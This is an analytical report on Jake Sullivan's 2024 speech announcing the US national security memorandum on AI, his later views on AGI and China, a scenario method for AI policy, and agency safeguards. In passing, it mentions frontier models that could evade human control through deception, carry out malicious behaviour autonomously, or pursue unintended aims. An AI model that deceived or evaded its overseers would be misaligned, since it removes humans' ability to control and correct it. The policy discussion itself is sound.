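# Jake Sullivan's October 2024 speech on AI and national security, and his later views on AGI and China

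## The speech, the speaker and the memorandum

On 24 October 2024 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's National Security Advisor, gave a speech on artificial intelligence at the National Defense University, a US government school for senior officers and officials in Washington. He announced that Biden had signed the first US National Security Memorandum on AI, which gave orders to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments. The memorandum, NSM-25, stayed in force until June 2026, well into the next President's term.

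Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) ties the term to performance on widely accepted public benchmarks, so a frontier model may no longer qualify a year later. Compute means the chips, data centers and power that developers need to train and run AI. Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad, and the Biden administration used them to restrict what China could buy.

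### Sullivan and his office

Sullivan was 47 when he gave the speech, according to David Wessel, who had hosted him the day before in Brookings' *Jake Sullivan on the US International Economic Agenda* (2024). He had clerked for Justice Stephen Breyer at the Supreme Court and risen through the Obama administration's foreign-policy staff. Harvard Kennedy School's faculty profile, *Jake Sullivan*, lists his posts there as deputy chief of staff to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, director of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, and national security advisor to then-Vice President Biden. His degrees are in political science, international relations and law, and he learned about AI largely on the job. In the speech he describes four years of meetings with scientists, company heads, engineers and civil society groups.

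The National Security Advisor, formally the Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs, advises the President and gets the departments to act together, but runs none of them. Congress created the National Security Council in 1947 to advise the President on how domestic, foreign and military policy fit together. The White House describes the council, with its committees and staff, as the President's principal means of coordinating the agencies, and the advisor leads that staff. Sullivan was therefore responsible for assembling an AI policy that needed work from Defense, State, Commerce, Energy and the intelligence agencies, but only the President could order them to carry it out.

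A week before Sullivan left office on 20 January 2025, a reporter asked him to name the greatest national security threat facing the incoming administration. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*, he chose the scale and speed of the change that AI would bring, rather than China or Russia. On 1 April, as Harvard Kennedy School had announced, he became its first Kissinger Professor of the Practice of Statecraft and World Order. He also co-hosts a podcast, *The Long Game*, and still speaks publicly about AI and China, most recently at a Harvard forum covered in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (October 2026).

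The school also publishes its professors' outside activities. Sullivan's include consulting for the investment firm DE Shaw and giving talks to Siemens and Citadel, another investment firm. His list includes no developer of frontier AI, and the school does not say which of the companies paid him.

### From executive order to memorandum

The memorandum originated in Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a long order on AI that he signed on 30 October 2023. Most of the order dealt with civilian matters such as safety testing, jobs, privacy and visas. In section 4.8, Biden left military and intelligence matters to a separate memorandum. He told his National Security Advisor and his deputy chief of staff for policy to oversee joint drafting by the agencies and to send him a proposed memorandum within 270 days. It had to cover how the national security agencies should adopt AI, including what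 safeguards to apply, and what they should do about adversaries' use of it.

The 270-day deadline for drafting the memorandum ran out on 26 July 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in June Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's director of technology, was saying it would come soon. Biden signed it in late October, almost a year after the order. The deadline did not cover the signature, so the October date does not show that Sullivan's office was late. Most of the memorandum is public. Its classified annex deals mainly with threats from adversaries, and a companion framework lists what agencies may and may not do with AI.

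The Constitution does not mention presidential directives such as the memorandum. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), a short guide for Congress, traces them back to George Washington and explains that most people accept them as part of managing the executive branch. Presidents keep renaming the national security kind. George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives, Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives, and Biden chose "National Security Memorandum". The name makes no legal difference. In the Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), Randolph Moss, then the acting head of its Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that a directive has the same effect as an executive order. He added that it stays in force after a change of administration until a President acts on it,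 unless the document itself provides otherwise.

NSM-25 bound only federal agencies and gave AI companies no duties. The agencies must carry it out within existing law and with whatever money Congress provides, and no one can enforce it in court. Biden made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the main point of contact for testing companies' frontier models before release, but the testing is voluntary. In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), held the day before the speech, a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding. A senior official answered that Congress was considering various proposals and that the memorandum was about commitments the government could make for itself.

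Moss's rule was soon tested when Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. That day, Trump (2025) revoked the 2023 order on AI and dozens of others in *Executive Order 14148*, but he left NSM-25 in place. He told his National Security Advisor to review all of Biden's national security memorandums and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. NSM-25 stayed in force for more than 16 months after he revoked the order that had called for it, until he replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

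### The audience and the Eisenhower letter

Sullivan announced the memorandum at the National War College, which is part of the National Defense University and teaches officers and civilian officials headed for senior posts. Officials on the White House call said he wanted to speak directly to the people who would implement the core of the strategy. The presidential election may have been another reason for choosing the college, though neither they nor Sullivan mentioned it. The election was twelve days away, Biden was not running, and most of the audience would still be in government service the following spring, whoever won.

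Sullivan opened by describing a letter that General Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his fellow commanders a few months after the Second World War ended. In it, Eisenhower proposed a new college whose main purpose would be "to develop doctrine rather than to accept and follow prescribed doctrine." In the military, doctrine is the body of principles by which forces plan and fight. Sullivan credited the college's people with helping to create the National Security Council and shape the Cold War strategies of containment and détente, and told the audience that it was now their turn.

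This is flattery, which is common in speeches at war colleges, but it also fits the argument that follows. If nobody can say how AI will develop, nobody in Washington can write final rules for using it, and the people who work with it will have to keep revising the rules. Sullivan returned to Eisenhower in the last minutes of the speech to ask them to do so.

### The speech in outline

Sullivan began with how AI differs from earlier technologies such as electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet. He said that it is developing faster, that experts disagree widely about what comes next, and that private companies lead the work while the government follows. He had mixed feelings about the private sector's lead. American companies had put the country ahead and spared taxpayers much of the cost of training, but the government now had to both rely on and protect the public from a technology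 it did not build.

Sullivan then gave what he called good news and bad news. The good news was that the United States was ahead and, he said, pulling further ahead thanks to the administration's work on talent, chips and safety guidance. He described the 2023 executive order as the most comprehensive action on AI that any country had ever taken. That claim is easier to defend because it covers only countries, which leaves out the European Union, whose AI Act had become law that summer. The bad news was that the lead was not guaranteed, and that having the best models would not be enough if rivals put theirs to military use faster. He compared this to having the best team and losing because it never took the field.

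The rest of the speech went through the memorandum's three "lines of effort":

- **Lead the world in developing AI.** Sullivan wanted easier visas for scientists and engineers, secure chip supplies, a great deal of new clean power for data centers, and more money for research. He asked Congress for help with the visas and the money. The memorandum also made foreign threats to the American AI industry, theft and espionage above all, a top-tier priority for the intelligence agencies.
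- **Use AI for national security.** Agencies should get the newest systems into service soon after companies build them, buy from firms that do not usually sell to the government, and share computing resources. Sullivan argued that clear safety rules would speed this up, because officials who are unsure about a tool hold back from using it.
- **Build partnerships abroad.** This part covered agreements with allies, a first round of talks with Chinese officials about AI risk, and a preview of new rules on which countries could buy advanced American chips.

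The administration described the third objective in different ways. In the memorandum, Biden defines it as a framework for international AI governance, and writes that the country should measure its success by the global norms it helps to build as well as by its technology. On the press call, an official summed up the third principle as governance of the agencies' own use of AI. Sullivan spoke of norms too, but he gave much of his time under this heading to competition, especially to offering other countries something better than Chinese digital infrastructure before they committed to it. These are differences of emphasis within one policy, but the speech alone would have made the third objective seem more competitive than the memorandum does.

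The Japan Times (2024) led its report with Sullivan's call to speed up military and intelligence use of AI. That is a fair reading of the speech, because most of what he asked of his audience was to adopt the technology quickly and carefully.

### What Sullivan left out

The terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are central to much of the debate about advanced AI, but neither appears in the White House transcript of the speech. AGI is AI that matches human performance across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans, and Sullivan's later definition adds that it can improve itself. In the speech, he came closest to these ideas when he said that current systems are "more generally capable" than the narrow tools of the past, and that some experts expected AI to keep growing exponentially and to bring one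 of the most significant technological shifts in history, perhaps within the decade.

He reported that view alongside the opposite one, that progress would soon level off, and did not choose between them or offer his own forecast. The closest he came was agreeing with a favorite line of Biden's, that the next 10 years will bring more technological change than the last 50, but that line is about technology in general.

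Sullivan also said nothing about humans losing control of AI. Almost all the dangers he described come from people: rivals who deploy faster, spies who steal, governments that use AI to watch and repress their citizens, and agencies that use it carelessly. He called for human oversight and for tests of how systems might fail, but only in a phrase or two each. Biden addressed the risk of losing control more directly in the documents behind the speech. His 2023 order included models that could evade human control through deception in its definition of the most worrying class. In NSM-25, he asked the AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models for abilities that included carrying out malicious behavior autonomously and automating the development of other models that could do the same.

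So the administration was aware of the problem, and Sullivan's own staff had helped write it into policy. It is unclear why he left it out of the speech, but the most likely reason is that he was trying to persuade cautious institutions to adopt a new tool. The omission does little to show that he thought AGI was far off or loss of control was far-fetched.

A military audience might also have noticed that Sullivan did not discuss autonomous weapons, the subject of reporters' first question on the White House call. He also did not mention the ban on taking humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, although an official on that call had given it as an example of what the new framework prohibits.

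Sullivan did not mention AGI or loss of control in his prepared remarks, but he may have done so in the discussion that followed. He closed by saying that he looked forward to "the conversation", and the White House transcript stops at the applause. A week later, the US military's media service posted a video of just under 64 minutes without a transcript, Hinton's *APNSA Sullivan AI Fireside Chat Hosted by National Defense University* (2024), in which "APNSA" is the abbreviation of Sullivan's formal title. The prepared remarks come to more than 4,000 words, or about half an hour at an ordinary speaking pace, so if the video covers the whole event, the discussion took up roughly the other half.

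## Planning for AI whose progress nobody can predict

Sullivan saw three differences between AI and earlier technologies: its speed, the disagreement among experts and the lead of private companies. These differences explain why he promised to keep updating the rules on how agencies use AI, and why he later published a method for choosing policies rather than a forecast, but no particular policy follows from them.

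### Speed, and the protein example

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Knowing the shape helps biologists find drugs. By 2018, Sullivan said, people had worked out about 150,000 protein structures, some after years with microscopes and X-rays. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then showed that software could predict a structure without laboratory work. By 2022 it had released predictions for hundreds of millions of proteins, nearly every one known to science.

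The figures are about right. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, held close to 150,000 entries at the end of 2018, though many proteins had more than one entry. DeepMind's 2022 release contained predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. The comparison slightly overstates AI's progress because it sets measurements beside predictions, some of which are much less certain than others. Even so, few people planning research budgets in 2018 would have assumed progress on this scale.

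It is less clear how far the example applies to national security. DeepMind trained its system on structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and researchers could check its predictions against new measurements. An intelligence analyst judging a foreign leader's intentions has no comparable set of correct answers and may never learn whether the judgment was right. Sullivan asked the officers to imagine the same pace in nuclear physics, rocketry and stealth, where engineers can at least test what they build. One success in biology shows that AI can transform a field within four years, but it doesn't help much in predicting which field will be next. It does support his practical point that an AI application might look completely different in six weeks, let alone six years.

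### Two ends of expert opinion

Sullivan said he had asked scientists, entrepreneurs and company heads what to expect next, and their answers ranged across a spectrum. At one end, experts thought the AI revolution had barely begun and expected capabilities to build on themselves and grow exponentially, perhaps "well within this decade." At the other end, experts thought progress had leveled off or soon would. They still expected AI to matter a great deal, but mainly as people gradually applied existing systems.

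Sullivan said his job was to have the government ready for every point on the spectrum, from a plateau in AI progress to explosive growth, in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond. Preparing only for a plateau risks leaving the government badly unprepared if progress speeds up, while preparing only for explosive growth may lead it to neglect the ordinary work of getting useful tools to its staff. Much of NSM-25 makes sense in either case, including secure chip supplies and faster adoption. But Sullivan did not explain in the speech how to decide on policies that are right at one end of the spectrum and harmful at the other.

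### Companies in the lead

The U.S. government played an early and critical role in nuclear physics, space flight, personal computing and the internet. Sullivan noted that the Pentagon and other agencies also funded a large share of AI research in the 20th century, but that companies drove most of the progress of the last decade. In the speech he called the result a "healthy tension" and said the government was fully capable of managing it.

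He sounded less sure three months later. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an interview from his last days in office, he said that so much capability in private hands would require a new relationship between government and companies. He did not know whether that meant regulation and some public support or "something more ambitious than that." In February 2026 he told Walter Isaacson on CNN (2026) that the government was "in the passenger seat." He still considered the companies a huge national asset, but he worried about leaving so much to a few people whose duty is to their shareholders.

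Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who used to build AI systems for the US government, published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in *Foreign Affairs* on 27 January 2026. They write that many leading American labs are betting on superintelligence and spending heavily on enormous training runs rather than on safe deployment or wide use. Some would prefer to train abroad, where energy is cheaper and rules are looser. Washington cannot set these companies' production targets, but it can influence them through its purchases, research funding, permits and visas, and through what senior officials lead investors to expect.

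### What Sullivan thinks about AGI

Sullivan left AGI out of his prepared speech, but he had been planning for it for two years. In 2022, the year ChatGPT launched, he started a planning exercise in the White House Situation Room to prepare for AGI's possible arrival. He described the exercise to Billy Perrigo for TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published in August 2025. Officials from Defense, State, Energy, Commerce and two White House-level offices, one for science and one for intelligence, tried to anticipate what the United States and China would each do, and simulated how a race between them might go.

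The exercise was meant to cover the unexpected. Its results remain secret, but Sullivan has since revealed one of its assumptions. In The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, from January 2026, Tina Nguyen asked whether any scenario had the private sector's interests winning out over the government's. He said the planners had assumed Washington would keep its limits on chip sales to China, a central part of American policy, and conceded that this was perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part."

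Sullivan sounded more alarmed in his exit interviews than in the speech, though some of the alarm was the reporters' own, such as the phrase "God-like powers" in the Axios article. Sullivan himself warned of the spread of extremely lethal weapons, mass disruption of jobs and "an avalanche of misinformation," and added that he was not "an AI doomer." The same week, in Ezra Klein's New York Times interview *Biden promised to turn the page on Trump. What went wrong*, he recommended a book by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, highlighting its point that humans are for the first time inventing "not a tool but an agent." He found the book worrisome but did not agree with all of it.

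Sullivan gave the fullest account of his views in August 2025, when Nathan Labenz interviewed him on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that transformative AI within the next couple of years was "a distinct possibility" and that governments had to make policy on that basis. But he did not think it inevitable, or certain to come by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very smart people had told him that several things must happen first and might take a long time.

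He sorted the risks and opportunities into four groups: security, the economy, society and existential questions, meaning those about humanity's survival or complete transformation. The security risks were cyberattacks, biological weapons and "wonder weapons" in an adversary's hands. The economic risks were lost jobs and concentrated wealth, and the social risks were misinformation and alienation. He listed benefits in these groups too. He wanted to concentrate on these three groups and called the existential one "too imponderable at the moment." When Labenz pressed him, he said he took existential questions seriously but felt less equipped to answer them than to work on, say, better social insurance for people who lose their jobs.

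This differs from what he told TIME mostly in what to do first. He said there that the darker view of AI risk might well be correct and that it called for very assertive policies. He also spoke of "dramatic misalignment," meaning AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend. He had also read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. He shared it widely and called technologists to ask how right it was. Some told him it was totally credible, and others said it was less so.

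Labenz objected that the order in which Sullivan would do the work assumes there is time for it. Labenz thought a company might set off an "intelligence explosion," in which AI improves AI faster and faster, within two or three years. If so, he could probably do little about it, so he too had ended up preparing for slower and more mundane futures. Government measures such as social insurance and guidance for agencies may likewise achieve very little in the case with the highest stakes.

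Sullivan replied that he was not giving up. Solving the problems already in view would produce policy tools and give officials and technologists practice in working together, which would help if the extreme case arrived. This is reasonable up to a point, since better cyber defenses are useful whatever happens, and officials who already test models with the companies will understand a crisis sooner. But practice takes years, and in the same interview Sullivan said that Congress tends to act on such subjects only after real harm, and then has to catch up. If *AI 2027* is roughly right, there may be no later chance to use what everyone has learned. It is also not obvious that experience with job losses would help anyone control a system smarter than its makers.

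His position has since shifted a little. In August 2025 he told Labenz that he had a hard time with big abstractions such as new social compacts and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable. Five months later, his essay with Feldman defined superintelligence partly by recursive self-improvement and proposed a new social contract for one of the futures it described.

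### Eight worlds

The essay supplies the method that the speech lacked. In place of a single spectrum from explosion to plateau, Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions and allow two answers to each:

- **Will AI reach superintelligence?** The alternative is "bounded and jagged" AI, which hits limits for an extended period and is brilliant at some things, such as coding, while poor at others, such as judgment.
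- **Is it hard to catch up with a breakthrough?** Catching up is easy if rivals can steal or imitate a model. It is hard if the breakthrough depends on hardware, data and expertise that they lack.
- **Is China racing to the frontier?** It might instead concentrate on using AI widely and copying American advances as they appear.

The essay's eight numbered worlds are the possible combinations of answers to three questions, each with two answers. The table gives the main advice for each world, along with two sets of probabilities. These probabilities are only illustrations, and Sullivan and Feldman don't assign any themselves.

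| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main advice | Chance, example A | Chance, example B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Mobilize government and industry, guard the technology, seek restraint with Beijing | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and slow down for safety | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Strengthen national defenses, keep rogue groups out | 0.12 | 0.24 |
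| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build safeguards | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily and adopt AI widely | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | Spread the benefits and export safe systems | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Get American systems into use abroad first | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Compete on adoption, where open models probably dominate | 0.12 | 0.04 |

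Policymakers begin by choosing a base case, the world they think most likely, and ask whether a proposed policy makes sense there. They then consider the worlds where the country is most exposed, World One above all, even if they think those unlikely. Next, they hedge by preferring policies that work in several worlds or that they can reverse, and avoiding those that would do serious damage if the base case is wrong. Intelligence agencies watch for signals, such as the pace of frontier AI progress, how quickly rivals copy new capabilities, and changes in Chinese investment, and revise the odds of each world.

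Sullivan has not named his own base case. On CNN he said that the heads of major American labs would put us in World One, and a few minutes later he called easy catch-up a "totally credible scenario." That fits the essay's purpose of getting people to state their assumptions, but it also leaves readers unable to tell which of the eight sets of advice he would follow now.

### A worked example: releasing model weights

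Suppose officials must decide whether to encourage American companies to publish the weights of their strongest models. Weights are the numbers inside a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. TIME reported that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 urged companies to release open versions of their models so that the world would not come to rely on Chinese ones.

Sullivan and Feldman's essay gives opposite advice on sharing AI models for different worlds. In World One, where superintelligence is coming and is hard to copy, they want model weights protected against theft, so giving the weights away would make no sense. Secrecy gains little in World Seven, where AI is limited, copying is easy and China is racing. There they suggest openly releasing or widely licensing safe versions, so that other countries build on American systems.

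In Example A in the table, the probability of superintelligence is 0.4, of hard catch-up 0.5, and of China racing 0.6. World One, where all three hold, has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12. In World Seven, the first two outcomes are reversed and China still races, so its probability is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18. Officials who considered only these two worlds would find release attractive, because World Seven, which favors it, is 1.5 times as likely as World One.

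Officials also need to consider how much is at stake in each world. If release would bring a benefit of 1 in World Seven and a harm of *H* in World One, it is worthwhile only when 0.18 is greater than 0.12 × *H*, which means *H* must be below 1.5. Arming a rival during a race to superintelligence could easily be more than 1.5 times as bad as losing some customers to Chinese models. Release also can't be undone, which makes it a worse hedge. Companies could instead publish models somewhat behind their best. Officials could end that policy later, though they could not recall models already published.

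In example B the chance of superintelligence rises to 0.8 and the other two numbers stay the same. The probability of World One doubles to 0.24 and that of World Seven falls to 0.06. Release is then worthwhile only if the harm is less than a quarter of the benefit, which leaves little case for it. Two officials who agree about China and about copying can therefore reach opposite conclusions on open weights because they disagree about how far AI will advance, and the method is most useful for exposing disagreements of that kind.

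Multiplying the probabilities is doubtful because it treats the three answers as independent. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that they are not. They say that whether China races depends partly on how Beijing judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up, and that China would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. If China races with probability 0.9 when superintelligence is within reach and 0.4 when it is not, the overall chance that it races is still 0.6, as in example A. But World One now has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18, and World Seven 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. These two results are the reverse of those in example A, even though the three overall probabilities are the same.

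Publishing a strong model's weights also changes the odds, because it makes catching up easier. Officials who publish them because they believe copying is easy will help make it easy. The method can still work, but officials should estimate the probability of each world as a whole, and do so again for each policy, rather than multiply three separate guesses.

### The pace of progress in late 2026

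METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how fast frontier AI is improving. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in the time humans typically need, that the model completes half the time. For frontier models, this was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons had been doubling every four months, and the update found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

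The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the human testers take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one plausible kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If horizons double every four months, an error that large equals about five months of progress, which hardly matters to someone planning for 2030. If METR used stronger human testers on the harder tasks, that could bias the doubling time, but the public data do not allow a test for this.

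Experts who told Sullivan in 2024 that progress had leveled off were wrong about tasks of this kind. Their case is stronger for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results and so works best in fields like coding and mathematics, where, as with proteins, there are right answers to learn from. In late 2026 it is fair to call AI "jagged" but not, so far, "bounded".

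Whether AI will reach superintelligence depends heavily on how much it speeds up AI research, and Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of that effect. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported no significant acceleration of its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. He may have meant only that AI now helps to build the next models, which is a weaker claim than Sullivan and Feldman's idea of a system that teaches itself to become ever smarter. Even so, his statement is hard to reconcile with the company's October report.

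Evidence from Anthropic, another leading developer, suggests a larger effect. METR studied the company from the inside and, according to Newsroom America, found that the speed of progress may have doubled. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought. He changed his mind less about whether an intelligence explosion would follow, which he still calls "far from inevitable." Even unlimited numbers of automated researchers would need computing power to run experiments, and a shortage of it could hold them back.

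An official who began 2026 with the 0.4 from example A would have good reason to raise it, and so to become warier of releasing the strongest weights. How far to raise it is harder to judge, because the companies hold the most useful evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Even the people at METR and Anthropic who saw all of it remained quite uncertain how to interpret it.

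## Getting defense and intelligence agencies to use AI safely

Much of Sullivan's speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), rests on the point that frontier models, however fast they improve, do not help an agency that does not use them. He argued that rivals that adopted AI faster could erode advantages the United States had built over decades in space and under the sea, even if their models were weaker. He added that rivals were unlikely to hold themselves to the same principles.

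The argument is strongest when the gap between the models is small. A country that uses a slightly older model every day for logistics, intelligence and cyber defense will probably get more from AI than one that limits a better model to a pilot project. If the better model can do things the older one can't, a few months' delay in deploying it matters less. Of the possible worlds in Sullivan's later essay with Feldman, fast deployment matters most in those where AI stays bounded and catching up is easy.

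Sullivan gave no evidence in the speech that rivals were deploying AI faster. In August 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he called slow adoption his biggest concern about the US military. He blamed the Pentagon's bureaucracy, Congress and the big defense contractors. He thought China's military was "better situated" to adopt AI quickly, but again gave no examples. China's armed forces are a large bureaucracy too, so the comparison needs more support than he gave it. His complaint about the Pentagon is more credible because he had spent four years trying to get it to act.

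### "Uncertainty breeds caution"

Sullivan expected safety rules to speed up adoption by settling officials' doubts, though he admitted this was "a little bit counterintuitive." He cited the early railroads, where he said safety standards let trains run faster by giving people more certainty and making equipment compatible.

Sullivan gave no dates or figures for the railroads, but the history partly supports him. Air brakes, which Congress required on interstate trains in an 1893 law, let crews stop heavy trains more reliably and so run them faster. But air brakes improved the trains themselves, and only some AI safety work improves AI systems in this way, such as a test that exposes a fault which engineers then fix. A written risk assessment may be worth having, but it takes time and doesn't directly improve the system.

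Sullivan left out another reason to expect rules to help, which appears in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Government staff worry about breaking regulations they don't know exist. A list of forbidden uses, with a procedure for approving risky ones, tells them what they can do without endangering their careers. This is plausible, but it supports clear rules, not necessarily strict ones. An order allowing staff to use any approved chatbot for unclassified work would remove the same worry.

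Sullivan's claim would need evidence that agencies with clear safety rules start using AI tools sooner than similar agencies without them, or that approval times fell after the rules were introduced. Surveys would also help if staff who held back from using AI blamed doubts about safety rather than, say, slow purchasing. Neither Sullivan nor CSIS supplied such evidence. Harvard's Belfer Center has proposed a toolkit for reusing test results across similar systems and uses, so that agencies need not repeat tests. Safety work could save time this way, but the proposal doesn't show that agencies have become faster.

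### The orders in NSM-25

Biden gave the agencies dozens of tasks and set most of the deadlines a certain number of days after 24 October 2024. The table lists the main tasks and their due dates.

| Purpose | Responsible | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying AI | Defense and the office of the Director of National Intelligence | Set up a working group on purchasing | 23 November 2024 |
| Buying AI | The same working group | Recommend changes to federal purchasing rules | 22 May 2025 |
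| Sharing compute | Energy | Start a pilot project on running large AI systems across separate sources of AI and data | 22 April 2025 |
| Sharing compute | The agencies' chief AI officers | Report on combining AI work and systems | 24 October 2025 |
| Cyber dangers | National Security Agency | Be able to run rapid classified tests of whether models help attackers | 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear dangers | Energy | Complete a first evaluation of a frontier model | 22 April 2025 |
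| Cyber, biological and chemical dangers | AI Safety Institute | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 |
| Biological and chemical dangers | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Plan future classified tests | 22 May 2025 |
| Espionage | National Security Council staff and the intelligence director's office | Review intelligence priorities for threats to AI developers | 22 January 2025 |
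| Espionage | The intelligence director's office | List the likeliest ways to disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain | 22 April 2025 |

The working group on purchasing was to find ways to buy faster and to let companies without experienced contracting teams compete, but the council that oversees federal purchasing rules only had to consider its recommendations. On compute, Biden mostly asked for continuing guidance that would let several agencies buy and run general-purpose systems together. Sullivan also wanted officials to give AI developers timely warnings about cyberattacks and foreign intelligence operations.

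The AI Safety Institute's job was to find out whether a company's model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. Biden left each agency to judge whether a model was good enough for its own work. A model could pass either evaluation and fail the other, so one that worked well for an intelligence analyst could still give dangerous help to a terrorist.

### Bans, safeguards and waivers

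The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), the companion to NSM-25, sets the rules for agencies' own use of AI. It covers all new and existing AI in national security systems, while NSM-25 concentrates on frontier models. According to CSIS, officials kept the two documents separate partly to make the framework easier to amend, which fits Sullivan's promise to keep updating it.

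Agencies may not use AI for some purposes, such as inferring a person's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. Other uses count as "high-impact", such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist to inform a decision about that person's liberty or job. Agencies may use AI in these ways if they follow a set of minimum safeguards. One safeguard is a test in realistic conditions. If the test does not confirm that the system works and that the agency has reduced the risks enough, the agency should not use the system. Agencies had until 22 April 2025 to start applying the safeguards.

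An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following the safeguard would increase certain risks or hinder critical operations too much. The American Civil Liberties Union objected in October 2024 that the rules largely left national security agencies to police themselves. The waiver process supports that objection because, although the chief AI officer had to consult civil liberties officials and report each waiver to the National Security Advisor within three days, all of these people work for the executive branch.

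Agencies also had to publish the number of waivers every year. Those counts could have helped test Sullivan's claim that safety speeds adoption, because an agency that needs many waivers probably finds the safeguards slow it down.

CSIS doubted NSM-25 for a different reason. It credited the White House with identifying the right obstacles, including hiring, purchasing and security rules. But it noted that people had known about them for years and agencies had struggled to remove them, so another order from the President would not make that easy.

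### What the agencies carried out

Biden left office 88 days after signing NSM-25. By then only the 30-, 45- and 60-day deadlines had passed, and these were mostly for setting up committees and appointing chief AI officers. The 90-day deadlines, including the one for reviewing intelligence priorities, fell two days after Trump's inauguration.

The AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published test results for an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model in December. In June 2025 Trump's Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept voluntary testing among its tasks.

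Outsiders can't easily judge the rest, because some of the tasks were classified and Biden told the main agencies to report on their work to the President, by 21 July 2025. One visible advance in adoption came that month, when the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biden had asked for this kind of buying, but the Trump administration was also keen on it and might have done the same without NSM-25.

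In the August 2025 interview, Sullivan pointed out that the Trump administration had not discarded NSM-25, and he saw signs that it was also pushing agencies to adopt AI. But he said greater urgency was still needed. He said brilliant people in the Pentagon saw the promise of AI but still faced cultural and bureaucratic obstacles to using what already existed.

### The dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons

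SecurityWeek's 2024 report on Sullivan's speech mentioned mass surveillance and lethal autonomous devices among the possible dangers of government AI. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over both issues in early 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and on 26 February the company refused.

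The next day, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove it.

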